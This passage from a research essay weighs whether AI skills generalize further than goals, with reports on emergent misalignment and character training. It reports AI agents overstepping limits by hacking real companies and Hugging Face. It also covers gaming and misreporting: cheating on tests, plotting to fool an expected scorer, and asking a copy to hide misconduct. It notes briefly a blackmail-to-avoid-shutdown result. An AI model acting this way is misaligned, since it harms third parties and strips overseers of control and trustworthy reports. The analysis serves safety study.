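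They nevertheless expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, for two reasons. First, random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions can't be undone. Second, language models aren't built to optimize anything, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of this kind optimize a fixed objective exactly. The first reason is strong for agents that can't check their work. When the researchers averaged several answers from the same model, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but nobody can average several attempts at an irreversible action. The second reason seems weaker, because a system that only roughly optimizes a wrong objective could still do a lot of damage.

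A larger problem is that a model can be inconsistent across attempts without being incompetent in any of them. Suppose that a model does its job in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth skilfully deletes the records of its mistakes. Its error-incoherence would be 0.9, as in the first row of the invented example, even though every run was competent. Conversely, a model that misunderstands a rule of arithmetic makes the same mistake every time without having any unusual goal. The study provides good evidence that errors on long tasks vary a great deal from run to run, but less evidence about how many of these errors involve a wrong goal.

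### Whether the claim can be refuted

Competence doesn't always generalize further than goals. KataGo kept trying to win but lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Yudkowsky's version of the asymmetry claim applies only once a system's capabilities generalize far, though, and a supporter can reply that neither KataGo, which knows one game, nor a small model trained on four household chores is a general agent. Yudkowsky published this condition before the Go, household and Hot Mess results came out, so it wasn't invented to explain them, but it does mean that none of these failures can refute him.

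Researchers could still test the conditional version, for example by putting a system into 100 new situations and sorting the results. The numbers in the table are invented.

| System | Skill lost | Skill kept, intended goal | Skill kept, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Stronger | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The weaker system lost its skill six times as often as it competently pursued a wrong goal, which contradicts the unconditional claim. The conditional claim concerns only the 40 cases in which the system kept its skill, and the goal was wrong in a quarter of those. If goals fail "by default", as Soares says, that proportion should be well over half for systems whose skills generalize far. Evidence that the proportion rises as systems improve would support his claim, and evidence that it stays at a quarter or falls would count against it.

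The stronger system's goals are as reliable as the weaker system's, since the proportion is still a quarter. But it competently pursues a wrong goal twice as often, because it keeps its skill in twice as many situations. So the worry about capable systems with wrong goals doesn't depend on the conditional claim. Improving competence is enough to turn some harmless failures into harmful ones, even if goals carry over as well as before.

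The word "far" makes the claim hard to refute. Soares expects systems to behave well until they reach a critical level of capability, so a steady proportion below that level would not change his mind. If supporters can always say that the critical level is still ahead, no result will count against the claim. They could avoid this by naming a level in advance that is defined without reference to goals, such as learning a game with unknown rules as well as people do. In March 2026, the best AI model was nowhere near that level on ARC-AGI-3, but by September one was getting close. Supporters who think this is still not far enough should be able to name a level that is.

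Even with an agreed level, the count would be biased. An agent that has lost its skill usually fails visibly. A capable agent with a wrong goal may behave well while it expects to be checked, and researchers would then record it as having kept the intended goal. Good behaviour by a very capable system can therefore refute the claim only if researchers have another way to find out what the system is pursuing, such as examining its internals or observing it when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

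## Language-model agents that pursued unintended targets

In 2026, several organizations discovered that language-model agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Such agents write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called the *chain of thought*. This text may not fully reflect what determines an agent's choices, but investigators can learn from it what the agent took its task to be and whether it thought a step was allowed. They could only guess at these things for the CoinRun agent.

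An agent might attack the wrong system because of reward misspecification or goal misgeneralization. It might also have an acceptable goal but a false belief, such as thinking that a real company is part of an exercise, or it might blunder. Of these explanations, only goal misgeneralization directly supports the claim that skills generalize further than goals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. The instructions said that using any other method would count as failure. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 found a place to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company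 that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

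The agents were highly capable. One handed out hundreds of assignments, others specialized in parts of the attack, and some signed their messages cryptographically so others could verify the sender. Within about a day of getting into Hugging Face's servers, they had reached private database records and code there. But several crashed their own machines, and some confidently predicted system resets that never came. They did not achieve what they set out to do in the period METR studied.

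### What the agents were after

The agents had set out to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability, and the agents that started the message board were mostly stuck on such tasks. Within hours they could work out the correct flag for any task. But they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed immediately. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how it worked.

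METR used AI agents to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most agents joined, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts, from private datasets | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
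| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did the sorting, and METR had no time to check it closely. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its classifications may be too charitable.

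In the transcripts, METR found agents that stated plainly that Hugging Face was outside their task, and none that concluded the attack was an intended part of it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." These findings contradict early coverage suggesting that the agents had not known they were hacking, including a July report in Fortune (2026) that they might not even have considered their work cheating.

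Some limits did carry over. One agent recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But such scruples rarely changed what agents did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

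The wish to pass a test doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others information. Other agents persuaded one to end its run early for this purpose while it still had a very large budget. A researcher suggested that this might be because training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, they may have learned to help whichever agents they met, much as the sphere-visiting agent had learned to follow its partner.

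### Whether it was goal misgeneralization

The agents went to Hugging Face because they were mistaken about the scorer, but that mistake doesn't explain why they cheated. If they had understood the scorer, they would probably have submitted flags obtained by a forbidden method, which OpenAI didn't want either. The attack took sustained skill and the agents knew it was out of bounds, so it wasn't a blunder. Their behaviour best fits a goal like "get a passing score", with "help the other agents" as a second.

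How the agents acquired these goals depends on their training. If they sometimes passed automatically scored training tasks by forbidden means, then training rewarded passing by any means, and the agents carried over what they had learned. If cheating never worked in training, then "pass the check" and "solve the task as instructed" earned the same reward, and the attack would be goal misgeneralization.

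OpenAI's disclosures make reward misspecification a serious possibility, though they don't settle the matter. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's technical report describes planned changes to several stages of training, including reinforcement learning, which suggests that the company sees training as part of the cause. None of this shows that the agents earned more reward when they cheated.

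METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. In July, METR had urged AI companies to let outsiders investigate such root causes. According to The Decoder, METR wanted to know, among other things, whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The classification depends on the answer to the first question.

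The impossible tasks raise a further problem, because Shah and colleagues' definition applies only if the agents could still have achieved the intended goal. No agent could break into a target through a flaw that didn't allow it. The case therefore meets the strict definition only if the goal included staying within the rules, as OpenAI surely intended. Every agent could then have achieved the goal by stopping and reporting that the task couldn't be done.

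### Real companies mistaken for an exercise

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. In each of the six, the model had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told in its prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests.

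The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The target was real, though in two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The attack would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
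| An internal research model | 1 | At first that its targets were simulated, later that one was real | Stopped |

If a model attacks real systems only because it falsely believes they aren't real, it should stop once it learns that they are. The research model did stop, but only after it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a company's application. It is the clearest example of a false belief combined with an acceptable goal. Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were real and continued, so a false belief about where it was can't fully explain its behavior. In two runs, it decided that the real company was part of the exercise, so it may have falsely believed that it had permission. In the other two, finding the flag seems to have mattered more than whether the target was real.

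Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It recognised early that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of this view, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged. When automatic security scanners installed the package, it assumed they were actors in the exercise. Anthropic thinks the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

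Bushnaq's self-correction argument covers only errors that make a plan fail, which may help to explain why this mistake lasted. Mythos 5's belief that everything was simulated didn't hinder its plan, and giving up that belief would have meant abandoning its attack. Failure doesn't correct a false belief that supports the current goal, so some factual errors may be as durable as errors in goals.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and Opus 4.7's four runs do not fit it well. Anthropic also noted that only the newest model stopped, but cautioned that the three scenarios differed and were not a controlled comparison.

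According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a fourth incident came to light in August while Anthropic was gathering material for a review by METR, and the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude re-read. Anthropic says it found no further cases of similar or worse severity. According to noze, no prompt in the four incidents stated which systems were in scope, and each incident involved a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours.

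### How cheating changes a measurement of skill

Evaluators had seen a milder form of the same tendency in June, when METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

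| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The 11.3-hour estimate leaves out the competence a model shows when it cheats its way to a pass. But the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours doesn't measure how much further skill generalized than goals. Cheating on a hard task may be much easier than doing it, so the higher figure probably overstates what the model can do. The lower figure understates it if a model that cheated could have solved the task honestly.

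METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It believed, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR found the openness of the model's misbehaviour reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR might be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A fall in visible cheating, in this case or the others here, would therefore not be clear evidence of better behaviour.

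The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that every model it tested tried to cheat on at least some of its hacking tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI then had its own incident when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and live internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without the cyber classifiers meant to block misuse. The prompt was clearer than Anthropic's because it named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But OpenAI points out that it did not tell agents what they could use the open internet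 for, which AISI considers a possible cause.

AISI called the evidence on whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test "a mixed picture", in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked. By then, it evidently did not regard the incident as only a misunderstanding.

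Simulations reduce this uncertainty somewhat, because evaluators can repeat them many times without risk to anyone. In September, AISI reported on simulations of *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra engaged in these attacks without authorization more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Astra broke its limits more often, but this doesn't show that its goals were worse, because it is also better at hacking. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Suppose that two models each try an attack in 20% of their runs, and that the stronger one always succeeds while the weaker one succeeds half the time. The stronger model would complete attacks in 20% of its runs and the weaker one in 10%, even though both were equally inclined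 to attack. Counting attempts separately from successes would show how much of such a gap was due to skill.

Results from a broader set of tasks point the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, which recorded 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. The newer model may therefore stay within its limits better in general but break them more often in the situation AISI built. OpenAI warns in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

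### What the conditions of the tests explain

Across these cases, skill at hacking carried over to real companies, unfamiliar networks and, at Hugging Face, an organization of hundreds of agents. The limits on where to use that skill held in some runs but not in others. This is roughly what the asymmetry claim predicts, but the settings shared several features that made failures more likely or more visible.

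The companies and evaluators had turned off safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Such safeguards matter a great deal for the risk to the public, but blocking an attack doesn't change the goal that led to it. The models in Anthropic's incidents had their usual safety training, and METR understood that OpenAI's research model had not been built to be helpful regardless of harm.

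The prompts were also unusual in telling agents to break into computer systems, so attacking a computer was not in itself a departure from the task. Some prompts misdescribed the situation or left the boundaries vague. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had stated the scope clearly. If so, the designers' instructions were partly to blame, and an agent that fills a gap in its instructions badly isn't necessarily pursuing a different goal. Flawed instructions explain the Hugging Face case least well, because the agents there were allowed only one method and discussed that restriction at length while looking for ways around it.

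Developers often train models on tasks with automatic checks, and all these tests had a definite success condition. If such training sometimes rewards cheating, reward misspecification at least partly caused the failures, and the agents' goals did generalize from training to the tests. The problem may extend beyond tests, since training models on reward hacking has also led to other misconduct in experiments.

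Finally, people mostly hear about the striking cases. Anthropic's six runs were only about one in 23,500 of those it first reviewed, but most of those runs may have offered no route to a real target and no reason to look for one. In AISI's single challenge, about one run in twelve went wrong. At Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours soon joined the attack. Their decisions weren't independent, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages.

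Each rate measures how a model behaved in one kind of situation, not how often goals fail in general. A better estimate would come from running the same agents on tasks that differ in one respect at a time, such as whether the task is solvable, whether its limits are clear, or whether other agents are present. If stating the limits clearly brought the rate close to zero, most of these failures would look like misunderstandings. If agents given impossible tasks still crossed limits they could state correctly, as at Hugging Face, the fault would lie in their goals.

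## The opposite claim, that values carry over further than skills

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had more skill than restraint. People, by contrast, often have values about things they don't know how to do. In his review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes points out that he opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects AI systems to be like this, and gives his reasons in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). So does Quintin Pope, the critic who doubts that evolution is a good model of AI training. Byrnes summarizes their argument roughly as follows:

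1. It is usually much easier to find out what people want than how to bring it about.
2. If people can give an AI system preferences at all, they can therefore give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.
3. Human feedback, and observation of what people do, will teach the system enough about those preferences to guide it well past its present abilities.
4. When the system is unsure, it can ask somebody or act cautiously.

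The second step holds only if the system has already acquired the value. A CoinRun agent that never acquired a preference for coins has nothing to extend to new levels, however easy coins are to recognize. Optimists therefore need separate reasons to think that training will instill the value.

### Judging and doing

In training from human feedback, a *reward model* scores the answers. Developers usually make one by adding a small component, sometimes a single layer, to a large language model. Millidge says this component works well even though developers put little effort into it, and he takes this as evidence that judging is easy. He adds that, as far as he can see, language models judge whether a situation is ethical about as well as people do.

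The component can be small because the underlying language model has already done most of the learning, but it also inherits that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models and found that they differed significantly on several dimensions of human value. A reward model that needs little training may therefore still reflect values that nobody chose.

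Millidge also argues that a system that judges outcomes can be cautious. If it doesn't know whether people would like an outcome, it can assume that they wouldn't and avoid it, whereas an engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge design will hold must still find one that will. But this works only if doubt leads to caution, and Claude Mythos 5 talked itself out of its doubts about publishing its malicious package.

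Millidge argues from complexity theory that checking a solution is generally much easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, but filling one in may take an hour. He thinks the same is true of the world at large, where it is easy to see whether an imagined situation would be good and much harder to find a path to it.

This argument is more convincing for outcomes than for plans. Byrnes can reject a super-plague because he knows the outcome from the name. Most people couldn't tell from a list of changes to a virus's genes alone whether the result would be a plague or a vaccine. Predicting a plan's outcome is a skill, so a system's judgement of plans can't generalize much further than its understanding of the world.

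Millidge's other two reasons come from human life. He says people's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and very rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Byrnes gives an apparent counterexample. He thinks some current research on dangerous viruses carries a risk of catastrophic leaks far out of proportion to its benefits. Governments could stop this research, but some pay for it. If he is right, the people responsible are able to act on good judgement but lack it.

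Finally, Millidge observes that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. This is good evidence that values can be robust, but not that they match what somebody else intended. For example, a toddler who wants sweets in every shop she enters has a goal that generalizes well, but not one her parents wanted her to have.

Millidge says that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in systems trained partly by strengthening rewarded behaviour. He also warns that a reward model may have weaknesses that a more powerful model would find if developers trained it directly against the reward model without restraint. A reward model that judges ordinary answers well may do badly on answers selected to score highly.

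### A pointer to what the model already knows

Optimists also argue that a capable model needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but aligning it may need only a *pointer*, a small change that directs the model towards something it has already learned. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while tuning it to summarize texts cost thousands. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, uses billions of words or word fragments, but a few thousand pieces of human feedback can then be enough to make the model do the tasks people give it.

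A commenter on Byrnes's review adds that the knowledge is unusually rich. Language models have read millions of anecdotes and people's reactions to them, court judgments explaining what was right in particular cases, and thousands of philosophy books. Early humans had no comparable knowledge for natural selection to make use of.

A few thousand examples may be enough to point a language model at a concept it already has, but that doesn't show they point it at the right one. The model has a concept of what people want and a concept of what the people rating its answers will approve, and the same examples may fit both. This is the same problem as the coin and the end wall, though developers have more ways to influence the result. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on invented documents discussing a *model spec*, a developer's written account of how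 its model should behave. This training came between pretraining and the usual alignment tuning. Two models could then go through identical tuning and come out with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

So the tuning examples alone did not determine the value. The result also supports the optimists, because the documents changed what the model learned from the examples, and text is easy to produce. Similarly, Brown and Young found that maze agents' early goals persisted and shaped what the agents learned later.

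### Narrow lessons that spread

The most striking evidence that values carry over comes from experiments that made models behave worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in areas unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misconduct in this and related studies included harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research.

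Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score fell by 0.46 on a set of general questions about alignment and by 0.36 on a broader test of misalignment. The training worsened the model's behavior on other subjects at least as much as it worsened its medical answers.

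MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that misconduct can also spread when nobody demonstrates it to the model. They gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments with exploitable flaws. The models reliably learned to exploit the flaws, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. This is one way that unpunished cheating in training could lead to conduct like that of the Hugging Face agents.

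A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training selects one of them. Insecure code is what a careless or malicious programmer would write, so training on it makes the model more like such a person in general. Wang and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic characters, and pushing the activity along them made the model misbehave on many tasks. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked KataGo.)

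Follow-up work suggests that the same thing happens with milder traits. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character from examples in a single field and were then tested in others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. The sycophantic models still agreed with people too readily, and the hallucinating ones still confidently invented facts. The evil character carried over more weakly.

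What a model learns also generalizes further when the training setting is closer to the model's ordinary character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model under an instruction that gave it a role. When they had first made its responses in that role more like its default ones, what it learned in the role generalized more widely in all nine conditions they tested.

Emergent misalignment supports both sides of the debate. Training models to write insecure code also changed how they treated people, which is evidence that training teaches more than local habits. If a bad disposition spreads this far, a good one might too. But writing insecure code does not require a model to be deceptive about other things, so the models generalized a long way in a direction that the examples did not specify.

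How training generalizes can also change while the behaviour in training stays the same. Wichers and colleagues (2025) told models to misbehave during training, and the models were then less likely to misbehave when nobody told them to. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar method to reduce the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour. A plausible reason is that a model that cheats on request is being obedient, so the training doesn't reinforce a dishonest character. Developers can therefore influence which traits training reinforces, but only for behaviour they know about.

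### Teaching good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good dispositions spread as well as bad ones. They described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software on hundreds of warehouse robots before a visit, just to make their lights look brighter. A good answer suggests a way to avoid the update or suggests trying it on a few robots first.

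The researchers then replaced 5% of the data in a normal run of reinforcement learning with these conversations, and rewarded the model for showing the traits. They compared it with a model trained on the normal data alone with the same amount of computing power. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and its decline was significant on three.

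In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health and the tests were about other topics. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a large transfer from health conversations to code, although the model still did badly on a test that resembles the situation at Hugging Face. Its gain on the broad misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily have been chance.

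The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **The conversations themselves.** They used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they tried, while the trait-trained model improved on seven.
- **Refusals.** The trait-trained model refused more often, in 23.9% of the conduct tests against 13.2%, and in 2.7% of ordinary conversations against 1.5%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the questions that both models had answered.
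- **Recognizing tests.** A model might behave well only when a question looks like a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real use, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them.

The average gain on the tests drawn from real use was 3.6 points, well below the overall average. Those tests may have been harder to improve on, but one would also expect a smaller gain if some of the improvement depended on the model noticing it was being tested.

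Training in good conduct also made the model harder to corrupt. After the training on bad medical advice, its score on the alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model without the reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that this comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

A related approach, *character training*, tries to give a model a whole personality. Maiya and colleagues published an open version, Open Character Training, in 2025. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on a character and with emergent misalignment. The study used probes, small programs that read from a network's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Ordinary fine-tuning produced fluent role-play but changed very little of what the model treated as true.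 Emergent misalignment changed it broadly, well beyond the field of the harmful training. Open Character Training fell between the two, and in the larger model it began to change the model's view of the world as well as its manner.

A model may therefore speak in character without having the character's values. In these experiments, the bad disposition was instilled most deeply, though the researchers were not looking for the most effective way to instil a good one.

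### From conversation to action

Developers do much of their alignment training in conversation, then let models act through *tool calls*, which are commands that search a database, send a message or run a program. If values carry over well, a model that refuses to help with something harmful in conversation should also refuse to do it through tool calls.

A model's refusal in text often doesn't carry over to its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that say they won't look up patients' records while calling the tool that looks them up. It also cites an experiment in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful aims after people had reworded the requests, although the same model refused them in chat.

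Models vary widely in how often they refuse or object in words while taking the harmful action anyway. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive tool call, and found this mismatch in 8.57% of them. The share was 50.37% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.03% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls. Across all the cases, the model complied without objecting 86.19% of the time, so most of the failures were not cases of good values in speech failing to carry over to action.

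*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that alignment training on chat is unlikely to generalize to agents. In one case it reports, standard training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Such training may teach a model how to answer people without determining what it does when working alone.

Character training has had mixed results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that learned a character by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning against a written constitution. After training, they answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests. The researchers also asked the models open questions to look for subtle signs of bad values, and put them in situations where they could act. In one of these situations, two of the models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address.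 The table compares three versions of the character with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Model | Subtly misaligned answers | Harmful actions as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Character with assigned rules | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Character with rules grounded in values | 40.5% | 3.7% |
| Character with bare rules | 32.5% | 6.5% |

The models with assigned or bare rules took harmful actions significantly more often than gpt-oss-20b, but the model whose rules were grounded in values did not. Yet that model gave subtly misaligned answers most often. In this comparison, the models' answers were a poor guide to how they ranked on harmful actions.

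Better training can narrow the gap. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously bad things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then trained models on documents about the constitution that Anthropic writes for Claude, along with stories about an AI that behaves well. This material was unrelated to the dilemmas, but training on it could cut the misconduct by more than a factor of three. They suspect this works because the material teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. In the work at OpenAI, rewarding good conduct in conversations also reduced deceptive use of tools, though the training had not rewarded good conduct in tool use.

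Kutasov and colleagues nevertheless warn developers not to assume that standard human-feedback data will keep generalizing as training for skills changes. They found that models' good conduct generalized better after training in a broad range of safety-relevant settings.

### Knowing, wanting and seeming

Pessimists reply that optimists confuse knowing what people want with wanting it. A good con artist, for example, also knows what people want. This distinction is one reason to give little weight to a language model's good answers to moral questions, as Soares does in *A central AI alignment problem*.

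*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) shows that present-day models sometimes judge correctly that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. The researchers gave models with three different architectures the same scenario in two forms. In one, the model judged whether an action should be allowed or blocked. In the other, it chose its next action from several tool calls. Probes trained on the models' judgements could still detect the safety information in their internal activity while they were choosing an action, but interventions that changed the judgements had only a weak effect on the choices.

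So the models had the information but did not act on it. This weakens Millidge's first reason and the pointer argument, which both start from the model's knowledge of human values. It doesn't show that the models wanted something bad, because they may simply have lacked a reliable habit of consulting their own judgement before acting, a habit that developers could train.

Bushnaq has a different objection in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*. He argues that training may select against good values, because a system that really had them wouldn't earn the highest reward. He imagines a model with human-like empathy that scores slightly lower than a model that just does its calculus problems, because it spends part of its effort wondering whether doing ten million of them in a row is the best use of its time. Similarly, a sincere model will sometimes tell its raters what they don't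 want to hear, and earn less reward than an agreeable one.

On this account, the raters would fail to recognize good values even in familiar situations, and the problem would be reward misspecification. Bushnaq expects this problem to get worse as developers train models on longer tasks with more freedom, because it is harder to guess in advance which motives will score best on those tasks.

How much good character reduces a model's reward is an empirical question. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no reduction. Their trait-trained model solved 30.5% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 23.4% for the comparison model, and it also did better on graduate-level science questions. But their reward came from written criteria for good answers, and a model can learn to satisfy the criteria for truthfulness without becoming truthful. Such a model would also score well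 on most of their tests. The results are therefore evidence against Bushnaq's claim that good conduct loses out in training, but weaker evidence about whether the model's good conduct was more than an appearance.

### Supervision and autonomy

Byrnes thinks the two sides are largely imagining different systems, so both can be right about the one they have in mind. Optimists picture a model that works with people, who see most of what it does and can tell it what they think of each new development. Pessimists picture one that learns on its own for a long time, discovering new ideas and options that nobody has told it how to judge.

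He considers three reasons for optimism about the autonomous kind. The first is that people may stay involved at nearly every step. He agrees that they do with today's models, but expects them to stop because their involvement would prevent the gains that companies hope for. A tool that makes a researcher 50% more productive can leave the researcher in charge, but a tenfold increase would require systems that work things out on their own.

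Good motives might instead survive as the system learns. An AI system that works on protein design might use its creativity only on proteins, and never invent new ways to satisfy whatever drives its training gave it. Humans did not limit their creativity this way. A love of beautiful views once led people to climb hills, and some now satisfy it by playing video games. Byrnes considers this possibility neither safe by default nor hopeless, and says it depends on how the system learns.

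Developers may instead succeed in giving a system explicit goals by using tools to inspect its internals. Byrnes is only slightly encouraged by this, because such a goal would have to survive repeated changes in how the system understands the world, and there is no precedent for that.

The virus research raises a further difficulty. An AI system that followed human preferences would help people continue it. One that questioned those preferences might persuade them to stop, but its judgement would then have to come from somewhere else, and the argument that values generalize because people can easily express them would no longer apply. Byrnes mentions the option of giving systems social and moral drives like ours and accepting whatever they come to value, as people already do with each new generation of children.

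The same commenter objected that progress has been gradual, so developers can correct each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes answered that models have improved because people keep changing them, whereas humans improved without anybody redesigning their brains. He is concerned about a system that improves without such help, and he thinks we can't infer from the record so far how its values would change.

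### Where the predictions differ

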